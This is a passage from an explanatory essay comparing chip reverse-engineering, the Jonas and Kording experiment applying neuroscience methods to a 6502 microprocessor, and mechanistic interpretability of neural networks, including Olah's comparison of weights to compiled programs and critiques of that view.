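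| Compiler habits | Functions start, end and pass values in standard ways | Junk bytes mislead the disassembler, and extra jumps hide the loops |
| Modules made by people | Parts with one job have many connections to each other and few to the rest | The designer merges modules or duplicates their parts |
| A documented purpose | The analyst knows what to look for, such as a 48-bit register | The chip works correctly only with a secret key |

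Most of these obfuscation methods make the information harder to interpret but leave all of it in place, while hidden gate types and secret keys withhold some of it. Fyrbiak and colleagues argue that reverse-engineering a chip always succeeds with enough resources, so the only question is how much time and money it takes. That is plausible when all the information is present, but less clear when some is withheld, since no amount of study can recover a key that is not in the netlist.

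### Human analysts and language models

Studies of software analysts find that they repeatedly explore a program, form a hypothesis and check it. Experts seldom decompile the whole program. Hardware analysts alternate between searching the netlist by eye and running small programs to check what they have found. Hardware analysts are too few for large experiments, and one earlier study had to train students for 14 weeks to obtain nine participants. In *REVERSIM*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2023) therefore gave simplified circuit puzzles to 170 novices and intermediates. People who scored higher on a test of mental processing speed tended to do better. More experienced participants were not consistently better on the harder puzzles, though these had no memory elements and were far smaller than a real netlist.

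Language models can now do much of this work. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models access to IDA Pro and two small binaries that human analysts had already worked on. Each analysis could earn up to seven points for understanding. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts on both binaries and were much faster.

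Human analysts followed the program's structure and returned repeatedly to the same functions, while the strongest models collected code from all over the binary and rarely revisited any of it. The models' approach requires much of the program to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real binaries and found that 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the type of software, were too large for a million-token window even after decompilation.

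Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, tested whether models could turn a netlist of anonymous gates back into readable RTL. They required a proof that the RTL behaves exactly like the netlist. A copy of the netlist would meet that requirement, so they also required the RTL to eliminate more than 60% of the basic logic operations, for example by writing "counter + 1" instead of a chain of gates.

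The models succeeded in 6 of 21 combinations of model and circuit when given the whole netlist at once. The researchers then divided each netlist into pieces, gave each piece to a separate copy of the model, and had a checker prove every answer before other copies assembled them. This raised the number of successes to 17.

The division worked only when each piece contained all the logic that determines the next values of a group of related registers. When standard graph algorithms cut two of the circuits into pieces, some of similar size, no attempt succeeded, so small pieces were not enough. The largest circuit that the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and only one of four attempts on it succeeded.

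Some of the successes with whole netlists may have come from memorization. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered one publicly available circuit in four of five attempts, but failed all five times after the researchers changed the circuit's behaviour in four places. The method of splitting the netlist, used with a smaller model, recovered the changed circuit every time.

Circuits without memory are easier to recover because they have no registers or state machines to find. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, recovered all 30 such circuits from a design contest by letting a model choose which tests to run. The model's first description of one circuit was wrong, so it tested the sum of two inputs near a suspicious boundary. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512, which is how a signed 10-bit number overflows. With that correction, the description passed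 an exact check.

These results are hard to combine into an overall success rate. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) notes that study designs differ so much that it is often unclear how much of the work the model did and how much experts did.

Efe and colleagues also tested obfuscation. When they rearranged circuits without changing what they do, the divided method still succeeded in 35 of 39 attempts. When they locked circuits with a secret key, the method recovered the locked circuit but never the original. GPT-6.1 guessed the right key in 69 of 120 attempts, but an attacker without a working chip or the original design could not have known which guesses were right. Hiding the gate types had a similar effect. Even for a circuit of 43 gates, 379 interpretations remained after the researchers ruled out others by simulation.

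## What happened when neuroscience methods were tried on a microprocessor

Engineers who recover a chip's design know in advance that they will find gates, registers and a clock. Biologists who study cells and brains have no such list of expected parts, so they rely on more general methods, such as removing parts, recording activity and looking for correlations. Trying these methods on a machine that engineers already understand is one way to find out how much the methods can reveal.

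In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined biologists trying to work out how to fix a broken transistor radio. The radio has about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway. The biologists obtain many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. They then remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see what stops the music. One laboratory finds that the music depends on a long extendable object and names it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds radios that work without it but need a graphite object, which is named the Really Important Component. Someone later discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. An engineer would probably recognise the two objects as aerials for different wavebands, but the biologists know only that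 each is sometimes essential.

In Lazebnik's thought experiment, biologists can fix a radio if a part has visibly burnt out. They have little chance if several parts are out of tune, because tuning doesn't change what a part looks like or what it connects to. Lazebnik blamed biology's lack of a formal language. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules and gives the important quantities for each component, so an engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it will do. Biologists' diagrams mostly show which molecules affect which others. Lazebnik also argued that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one.

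### The experiment

Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment, but Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real experiment on a simulated 6502 in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the netlist that the Visual6502 team had recovered. They ran the opening seconds of three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded all 3,510 transistors, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The simulator completed only 1,000 clock cycles per second, too slow to play the games.

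Neuroscientists can rarely check a method of analysis against a known answer. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the problem as circular, because researchers can't test the methods without the data or know whether the data will be useful without tested methods. Methods tried on a processor can be checked, because computer architecture textbooks explain how processors work.

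Jonas and Kording would have counted that textbook account as understanding. Someone who understands the chip can name the modules at each level, from gates and adders up to the ALU and the instruction decoder, and explain how each module's outputs depend on its inputs. Jonas and Kording also mention two practical tests: whether you could repair a broken system, as Lazebnik proposed, and whether you could replace one part with an artificial substitute.

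This standard applies to the processor, not the games. The games' programs were stored in separate memory, outside the 3,510 transistors, so no analysis of the chip's wiring could have revealed how Donkey Kong works. The recordings do include the instructions that ran, because each one passed through the chip, but only someone who already knew the instruction set could have identified them. But the processor's organisation is entirely in its wiring, so missing data cannot explain a failure to find it.

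### Wiring and lesions

Connectomics maps all the connections in a brain. Jonas and Kording had earlier developed an algorithm that uses such a map, along with the distances between neurons, to group neurons into types. They had applied it to the part of the 6502 that contains three of its registers. One group it found consisted of transistors that store a value from one clock tick to the next. Two others mostly contained inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Another controlled when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires.

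These groups reflect real differences in what the transistors do. But a biologist would probably take them for different kinds of cell, even though the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. The groups also don't show what a register is for. The engineers who analysed Apple's Maggie chip grouped parts by their connections too, but they knew to expect registers and adders and could test each guess with a solver.

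A lesion is damage to part of a brain, and neuroscientists study lesions to find out which parts an ability depends on. Jonas and Kording simulated lesions by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. In 1,565 cases it drew all three, and in 1,560 cases it drew none. The remaining 385 transistors stopped one or two games. (The paper gives 200 for two games and 186 for one, which is one too many.)

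Jonas and Kording argue against calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because disabling it stops only Donkey Kong. The two programs described earlier, which multiply 6 by 7, can lead to the same mistake. Suppose an experimenter damages one part of the 6502 at a time, leaving the rest intact, and checks whether each program still returns 42.

| Damaged part | Repeated addition | Shift-and-add | Tempting conclusion |
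|---|---|---|---|
| Register Y | Works | Works | Y does nothing |
| Register X | Fails | Works | X is for repeated addition |
| Right-shift circuit | Works | Fails | This circuit is for shift-and-add |
| Adder | Fails | Fails | The adder is vital to everything |

The mistake about register X takes three steps:

1. With X damaged, repeated addition fails and shift-and-add works. This is a correct observation.
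2. Repeated addition therefore needs X, and shift-and-add doesn't. This is true of the two programs as written. If the programmer kept the counter in register Y instead, the results for X and Y would swap, although every transistor would be the same as before.
3. X is therefore a part for repeated addition. This is false, because X holds whatever a program puts in it.

The result of lesioning a transistor also depends on the program as much as on the transistor. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs to produce its first frame might be part of an adder, and Space Invaders might need the same transistor a minute later.

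Jonas and Kording note that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter controlled which code was running. For example, if damage breaks a program that only halves numbers but not one that only adds them, the damaged part probably helps decode or carry out a right shift.

### Recordings of activity

Neurons communicate with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A tuning curve shows how a neuron's rate of spiking varies with some property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had most recently displayed. A few transistors switched on much more often at certain levels of brightness, similar to neurons in the visual system.

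Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, and they knew that none was directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect the apparent responses to brightness came from differences between stages of the game. If a game runs one stretch of code while it draws a bright title and another while it draws a dark background, every transistor that the title code uses heavily will seem to respond to bright pixels.

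"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also looked for correlations between 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, but a model that assumed the transistors switched independently was badly wrong about how often many of them switched together. Sixty-four transistors form 2,016 pairs, so even slight dependencies can add up. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and often hope it will reveal how neurons interact. But transistors interact in a much simpler way and still produce a remarkably similar pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence about the mechanism that produces it.

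Many brain recordings capture the combined activity of a whole region instead of single neurons. Jonas and Kording imitated these recordings by averaging the switching of nearby transistors. Each region of the chip had its own rhythms, and slower rhythms were stronger than faster ones in roughly the proportions found in brains. Some neuroscientists take these proportions as a sign that a system keeps itself close to a tipping point, but that makes little sense for a processor. The rhythms are by-products of the chip's work and reveal almost nothing about how information flows through it.

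To study that flow, Jonas and Kording applied Granger causality to the regional averages. This method predicts a region's activity from its own past, then adds the past of a second region. If the prediction improves, the method counts the second region as an influence on the first, although both may simply follow a third. The method correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers influence the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong it also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A researcher who didn't already know the design could not have told the correct links from the wrong ones.

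The last analysis used all the transistors at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation tries to describe many recordings as combinations of a few underlying signals. Here there were six:

activity of transistor i at time t ≈ w_i1 · h_1(t) + w_i2 · h_2(t) + … + w_i6 · h_6(t)

Each h is a signal that varies over time, each w determines how much of that signal a transistor receives, and none of these numbers can be negative. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the most easily interpreted results. They then compared the six with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

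The clock and the other signals identified in this analysis are real parts of the chip's design, and this is the most successful analysis in the paper. But Jonas and Kording identified them by comparing the results with a list of the chip's known signals, and no neuroscientist has such a list for a brain. Knowing that a chip has a clock also doesn't explain how it adds or decodes. The analysis describes the chip's activity as weighted sums of six signals, which cannot express the rule of a NAND gate and leave out the hierarchy of gates, adders and ALU.

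### Objections

The paper divided neuroscientists. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, when Jonas presented the work at a 2015 workshop, some people said they had had the same idea years earlier, while others said he was attacking a straw man.

The recordings cover only the start of each game, so Jonas and Kording accept that much of what the chip can do would not appear in them. The three games also mix many operations, so they cannot isolate a single function. Simpler test programs would have helped, but Jonas and Kording left them for later work because neuroscientists have no equivalent for living brains. That is a fair reason if the question is how neuroscience works in practice, but it means the experiment didn't test how much the same methods could reveal with better-chosen inputs.

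Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to understand a chip doesn't mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. Jonas and Kording say they tested a "naïve use" of the methods, and they conclude only that neuroscientists would fail with their current approaches. Lewicki agrees with them that more data is not enough. He compares neuroscience to astronomy when astronomers had recorded the motions of the planets but had no theory of gravity.

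The experiment also left out a common method. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that neuroscientists can stimulate small groups of neurons directly and observe the effects. On a chip, an experimenter could vary the voltages on one transistor until its rule was clear, then study gates and then an adder, using the netlist to work out how the parts fit together. This would probably work, and it resembles what engineers do, but it depends on dividing the chip into the right modules. Benster notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy.

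Other critics object to the comparison between brains and processors. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that brains vary in their responses, have backup circuits and owe their structure to evolution. Jonas and Kording argue in the paper that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse than a brain, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts, all of which an experimenter can manipulate.

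That reply doesn't answer another of Sejnowski's points, that in the brain "the software is the hardware". Learning changes the connections between neurons, so a neuron can become specialised for a task, whereas no transistor in a 6502 can become specialised for Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, adds that engineers design each level of a computer to be independent of the levels above it. Correlating transistors with a game is therefore close to pointless, while similar experiments on brains have found neurons that respond to a particular famous person. This makes the 6502 an especially hard case for lesions and tuning curves. The experiment proves that these methods can produce convincing but false results, but it doesn't show how often they do so in brains.

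### The same methods in interpretability

Most of these methods have a counterpart in research on neural networks.

| Method tried on the 6502 | Counterpart for neural networks |
|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Looking for structure in the weights |
| Lesions | Ablation |
| Tuning curves | Top-activating examples: finding the inputs that activate a neuron most and looking for what they share |
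| Averages over a region | No close counterpart, because researchers can read every activation |
| Granger causality | Activation patching, which asks the same question but answers it by intervening |
| Matrix factorisation | Dictionary learning, for example with a sparse autoencoder |

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks. Researchers can read and edit every part, record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and study exactly the same network in different laboratories. Jonas and Kording had nearly all of these advantages with the 6502, so complete access is not enough to understand a system. But they didn't vary what the chip was doing in a controlled way. An interpretability researcher can isolate one computation from the rest by comparing two sentences that differ only in whether "key" is singular or plural,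 as in the earlier example.

Ablation can still lead to the Donkey Kong mistake of assuming that a part is specialised for the one task that fails without it. Suppose that removing an attention head stops a model from choosing between "is" and "are", but doesn't affect its arithmetic. The head might be specialised for verbs, or it might carry many kinds of information about earlier nouns. Unlike a neuroscientist with a patient, the researcher can quickly test thousands of other inputs to help distinguish between these possibilities.

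If one part can take over from another, removing either alone may have no effect, so combinations of parts may need to be tested too. The 6502 has 3,510 possible single lesions and about 6.2 million pairs, and the number of possible combinations of any size has 1,057 digits. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes theoretical results in which the number of interventions needed for a complete account of a network's circuits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This is a worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. The article also describes "localisation illusions", in which an intervention wrongly ties a function to one part of a network.

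Top-activating examples can mislead researchers in the same way as tuning curves. A neuron in an image network that responds to photographs of dogs may be detecting a whole head, an ear or the texture of fur. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* recommends starting from random noise and adjusting the image until the neuron responds strongly. Features appear in the image because they increased the response, although the result also depends on the constraints researchers impose to keep the image recognisable. This gives much better evidence about what activates the neuron, but researchers still have to change the neuron's activation to find out how the network uses it.

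The weaknesses of factorisation carry over more directly to neural networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Like the analysis of the chip, this method describes activity as a sum of components, but it uses more components than there are neurons and pushes most of them to zero on any given input. *Methodological disaster zone* warns that in practice the reconstruction always loses some information, and that the set of components may not be unique. *Trading places* adds that a simplified description can fit the data used to produce it but fail on a new kind of data.

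To interpret a component of a neural network, researchers often have a language model write an explanation of it, predict its activity from that explanation, and score the explanation by how well the prediction matches the actual activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate trained networks from random ones. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a component reflects something the network learned, just as brain-like rhythms in the 6502 were not evidence of brain-like computation.

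The errors of Granger causality are the easiest to avoid in a neural network, because a researcher can change one activation and observe the effect on another instead of inferring it from predictions. Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that interpretability methods, including activation patching, repeat the chip experiment's mistake of relying on correlations. Patching is an intervention, so the criticism doesn't apply to it, but it does apply to attention maps, which show how much each position takes from the others, and to probes, which are small models that predict a property from activations. Seol argues more convincingly that the chip experiment lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, since engineers have such a theory when they search a netlist for an adder.

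Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the chip experiment using activation patching or sparse autoencoders. The language models that recovered designs from small netlists worked on a similar problem, but they used engineers' methods, and the test of success was a proof. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a related experiment, in which neuroscientists would try their tools on artificial networks. Unlike the 6502, a trained network has no known answer against which to check the results, but the paper argues that the attempt could still push neuroscientists to define understanding more precisely. If extensive analysis found no simple account of these networks, neuroscientists would also have to consider whether one exists for the brain.

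## How the comparison was carried over to neural networks, and where it breaks

The 6502 experiment compared processors with brains. Interpretability researchers more often compare neural networks with software, largely because of Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. Olah was comparing networks to code by 2015 (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*), and he later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the parts of one image that most affected a model's decision about it, whereas Olah wanted to know how a network handles images in general.

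### From cells to compiled code

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks, based mainly on InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. Each one is a direction in activation space, which may be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read algorithms from those weights.
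3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called this universality.

The researchers' best evidence concerned neurons that detect curves. Images adjusted to activate these neurons were full of curves, and when the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next started to respond. They also inferred a curve-detection method from the weights, then set new weights by hand to carry it out. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. The evidence for universality was weaker, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several networks with different designs.

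*Zoom In* mostly compared networks with living things and presented its claims as speculative. It followed the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

The comparison with software became explicit a year later. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Visualizing Weights* that a network's weights are like compiled instructions and its neurons are roughly like registers or variables. A picture of what activates a neuron can then do the job of a variable name. Elhage and colleagues applied the comparison to transformers later that year, and Olah (2022) set it out in full in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*:

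| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor, or a program that imitates one | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

### Olah's argument for finding the variables

Olah used the table to argue that one task matters more than any other in interpretability:

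1. A network has too many possible inputs for anyone to check its response to each one.
2. Programs have the same problem, but their code is a compact description of what they do on every input. A network's weights are also a compact description.
3. Code makes no sense to a reader who doesn't know what its variables stand for. The line "y = x + 5" could be about anything.
4. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so it makes no sense to someone who doesn't know what the two activations stand for.
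5. The central task is therefore to divide a network's activations into parts that people can understand separately.

The first step is hard to dispute. Olah considers the objection that researchers need to understand only realistic inputs, but even those vary in a huge number of ways. For example, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side.

The second step is true, but weights that are compact compared with a list of every possible response may still be far too long to understand. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, more than five million times as much as a 6502's memory can hold. Olah replies that operating systems are also very large and that people often do come to understand them. But people wrote those operating systems, and divided them into parts that others could work on separately.

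The third step holds for programs, although Olah adds that variables ultimately get their meaning from how the program uses them. Register X in the repeated-addition program, for example, is a counter only because of how the instructions use it. Researchers therefore have to work out a network's variables and the meaning of its weights together, rather than finding all the variables first.

An example from InceptionV1 supports the fourth step. The weights connecting a neuron that detects right-facing dog heads to one that detects a head with a neck look like an arbitrary grid of numbers. Once researchers know what both neurons detect, the grid makes sense, because the weights are strongest on the side of the neck where the head should be.

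Olah goes further, suggesting that if all the features were understandable, each weight could be understood independently as a connection between two of them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this idea in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and rewrote it as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and predictions. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to a prediction makes "utions" more likely, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

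This connection does only harm. It exists because the model has to pass a huge number of connections through a residual stream with 256 entries, where they interfere with one another. It links two ordinary tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain it. A researcher who read the model's largest weights as its program would have counted this harmful connection as one of the instructions.

When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by about 0.01, compared with a total loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. But the rewritten model had started with roughly 331 million connections, and tens of millions of useful ones remained. They suspect that a different choice of units would leave fewer. In this model, knowing what two units mean was not enough to tell whether the weight between them mattered.

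The final step also depends on whether activations divide into parts that can be understood separately. Computer memory usually does, because processors work on whole bytes. Olah argues that the function each neuron applies to its total input similarly makes a network more likely to give features their own neurons. Some neurons still respond to several unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between those meanings. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting them overlap.

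### Three ways to match a network to a computer

Olah's table treats the weights as a program, but they can also be compared to a computer's wiring, which changes what counts as the program.

| | Hardware | Program | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as a binary | Architecture | Weights | Activations |
| Weights as a netlist | Architecture and weights | Part of the wiring | Activations |
| Weights as hardware | Architecture and weights | Prompt | The text so far |

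Comparing a network's weights to a compiled binary, and its architecture to the processor that runs it, explains why two models with the same architecture can behave differently, just as one processor can run two programs. It also explains why researchers have to name everything they find. The first step is easier for networks, because the architecture specifies exactly what each weight multiplies, whereas disassembling a binary can go wrong because instructions and data look alike. Later steps are harder for networks. A standard transformer runs every layer once for each token, whatever the text, so it has no jumps or loops to divide it into blocks.

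A neural network's weights are like a netlist, because the connections are the program. Changing what the network does means changing its weights, much as changing what an adder does means rewiring it. The stored-program argument doesn't apply to a single prediction, because the network is then like a circuit without memory. Its output scores depend only on its weights and the text it receives.

The weakness of this mapping is that a neuron has far more connections than a logic gate. A NAND gate has two inputs, while each MLP neuron in even the tiny model that Turner and colleagues trained has 256 reading weights and 256 writing weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything that a given simple task didn't need,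 and many of the remaining circuits were easy to follow. But for a fixed total number of weights, models with more zeros were worse at predicting text. The method also doesn't by itself explain an existing model, because it trains a new one that is easier to read.

**Weights as hardware and the prompt as a program.** People use one language model for many tasks by giving it different prompts, and several results show how far this can go. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it would work as a computer when its output was fed back in as input. The input contains a list of commands, a memory and a space for working. Nine layers are enough to carry out a single instruction called SUBLEQ:

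- Subtract the number at address A from the number at address B, and store the result at B.
- If the result is zero or less, jump to instruction C. Otherwise continue with the next instruction.

Programs made only of this instruction can compute anything an ordinary computer can. A longer program needs a longer input but no extra layers. Giannou and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the comparison with processors, and note that their method has nothing in common with how developers train real language models.

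Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They constructed one fixed transformer that can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt. For each function f there is a prompt p, which doesn't depend on the input x, such that

readout(generate(p followed by x)) = f(x)

Here "generate" means running the transformer until it produces a stop token, and "readout" means picking the answer out of the resulting text. The prompt lists instructions for a simple machine with two tapes. The transformer carries them out one at a time and writes down each step, so it can reconstruct the state of the tapes from the text. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified kind of attention and unlimited space for the steps, none of which real models have.

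Other researchers used real models to run a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. It finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds the symbols the rule specifies to the end of the string, deletes some from the front and repeats. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) built a 2,027-rule Lag system that can imitate any other computer. They then found a single system prompt that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply every rule correctly. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same with Llama 4 and a system of 1,857 rules. In both cases the string can grow longer than the model's context window, because the model reads it a piece at a time.

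Lewandowski and colleagues also got untrained networks with random weights to apply all 1,857 rules. They left the networks unchanged and trained only a code that translated the system's symbols into inputs and the networks' outputs back into symbols. They conclude that a network can run any program even before training, and that training makes it easier to program because people can use ordinary language instead of a specially constructed code. A reverse engineer who proves that a network can run any program has therefore found out almost nothing about what it has learned.

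A researcher could understand exactly how Llama 4's weights make it apply each of the 1,857 rules and still not know what the model would compute, because that depends on the string, which can contain any program.

The same is true of more ordinary prompts. A user might ask a model to multiply 6 by 7 by repeated addition, writing down each total, and then ask it to use shift-and-add instead. If the model follows both prompts, it runs two different algorithms with the same weights. Someone who understood the weights perfectly but hadn't seen the prompt couldn't know which algorithm to expect.

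Someone who has a network's weights and the prompt has all the information needed to predict the output, but may have no faster way to do it than running the network. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent in some environment is generally to run it there. The post presents this as plausible but unproven, and many computations do have shortcuts. For example, anyone who recognises that a prompt describes multiplication can predict the answer without following each step of the network's computation.

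Trained weights also encode much more task-specific behavior than a 6502's wiring. A language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" without being given instructions on verb agreement, whereas a 6502 does nothing useful without a program. The netlist mapping therefore works best for a single prediction, and the hardware mapping is more useful when a model follows instructions over many written steps.

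### Where the comparison breaks

In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training turns a goal directly into weights, without anything like source code in between. An analyst studying a binary compiled from source code knows that a readable version once existed, but an analyst studying a network has no such assurance and no original against which to check a proposed explanation.

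Researchers also can't rely on asking what a sensible programmer would have written. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. Few programmers would have thought of this cue, which works as long as most photographs of fish show anglers holding their catch.

Engineers can expect a chip to contain modules such as registers and adders, but nobody divides a neural network into modules. Neurons and attention heads are less helpful as units because both often do several unrelated jobs. Researchers therefore have to discover what kinds of parts a network has as well as what each part does. Training does produce some divisions. For example, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which suppress each other before a later layer combines them.

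A neural network's activations vary continuously, while a digital chip treats every voltage as either 0 or 1 and so ignores small errors. In a network, many small effects can add up to a large one. Voss and colleagues usually examined only a neuron's largest weights, because there were too many small ones to look at, and they didn't know how much of the network's behaviour depended on the rest. Explanations of networks are therefore usually approximate. The Maggie team could prove that a group of gates was an adder for every possible input, but a description such as "this neuron detects curves" may have exceptions.

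A network also has no standard data formats. The 6502's manual gives the meaning of 101, and engineers know the usual ways of storing numbers and text. Each network develops its own representations during training, so researchers may have to find the direction for "plural" again in every new model. This would be much easier if different networks learned similar features, a hypothesis called universality. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features", which would partly serve as a manual. If universality is mostly false, they expect that researchers will have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

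Networks also tolerate damage much better than chips do. Disabling one transistor in the 6502 often stopped all three games. Language models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove whole layers, as Hendrycks and Hiscott note in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). One likely reason is that each layer only adds to the residual stream, so removing one layer leaves the other layers' contributions in place. This tolerance makes ablation results harder to interpret.

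In one respect, networks are much easier to study than chips. A model's file lists every weight exactly, so researchers don't have to reconstruct the network from photographs as they would a chip, and they can undo any change they make. Voss and colleagues point out that neuroscientists would greatly value this kind of access, because a map of the brain's connections shows which neurons connect but not how strongly.

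### Networks as organisms

Olah and colleagues suggest treating a network as something like an organism. Nobody designed the mechanisms in a cell, and biologists have learned a great deal about them without looking for source code. They make claims about particular parts and test them by experiment. A claim about a circuit in a network can be tested the same way, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

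*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this kind of testing in its definition of the field. It requires explanations to be falsifiable and to describe the causal process inside the model from end to end.

Following the analogy with biology, researchers also look for motifs, which are patterns that recur in many circuits. For example, InceptionV1 detects two cases of dog heads separately and then combines them. Understanding such a motif once could help wherever it appears. The value of this approach depends partly on universality, the extent to which different networks contain similar structures. Olah and colleagues ask whether biologists would study cells in general, or only those of a few important species, if every species had completely different structures in its cells.

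The comparisons to software and to biology are compatible, and Olah uses both. He says in his talk that understanding a real network is probably harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without any prior knowledge of it. He adds that nobody concludes that cells are impossible to understand because biology is difficult. The two comparisons differ mainly in what counts as success. A biologist would regard an account of a few circuits as a normal result, while someone who wants source code would regard it as a fragment.

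### Doubts about mechanistic explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott agree that networks resemble natural systems but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up every neuron's contribution. They argue that networks are also complex systems, in which many weak connections produce behaviour that no part shows alone. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, and cite experiments in which researchers used such patterns to make models more honest.

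They also doubt that anyone could condense an advanced model's behaviour into a paragraph, because its weights take up terabytes. If someone could, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. This is a strong argument against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but reverse-engineers don't expect one for an operating system either. They write long descriptions and consult the part they need.

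Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. They argue that a model's complexity exists largely to handle exceptions, which a short explanation has to leave out and which are also where many of the dangers lie. The tiny model that Turner and colleagues studied fits this concern. By their estimate, about 8 million of its 331 million connections provide 90% of the total benefit, but reaching 99% takes about 45 million. Most of the connections a researcher would have to read contribute very little on average, though they may matter a great deal for a few inputs.

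Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe more than a decade of disappointing results. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found components involved in a particular task, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In another, some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. That failure is weak evidence against mechanistic interpretability, since Olah coined the term to distinguish his work from saliency maps.

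Saphra and Wiegreffe find that researchers use "mechanistic" to describe research into causal mechanisms, any research into a model's internals, work by a particular community, or interpretability research in general. They also show that researchers studying language models had been using many of the same methods for years before the newer community adopted them. They criticize the field's language and its neglect of earlier work, but support its aim of understanding models. The ambiguity affects the comparison with reverse-engineering because researchers can describe their work as reverse-engineering a network when they have only found a correlation between an activation and an input.

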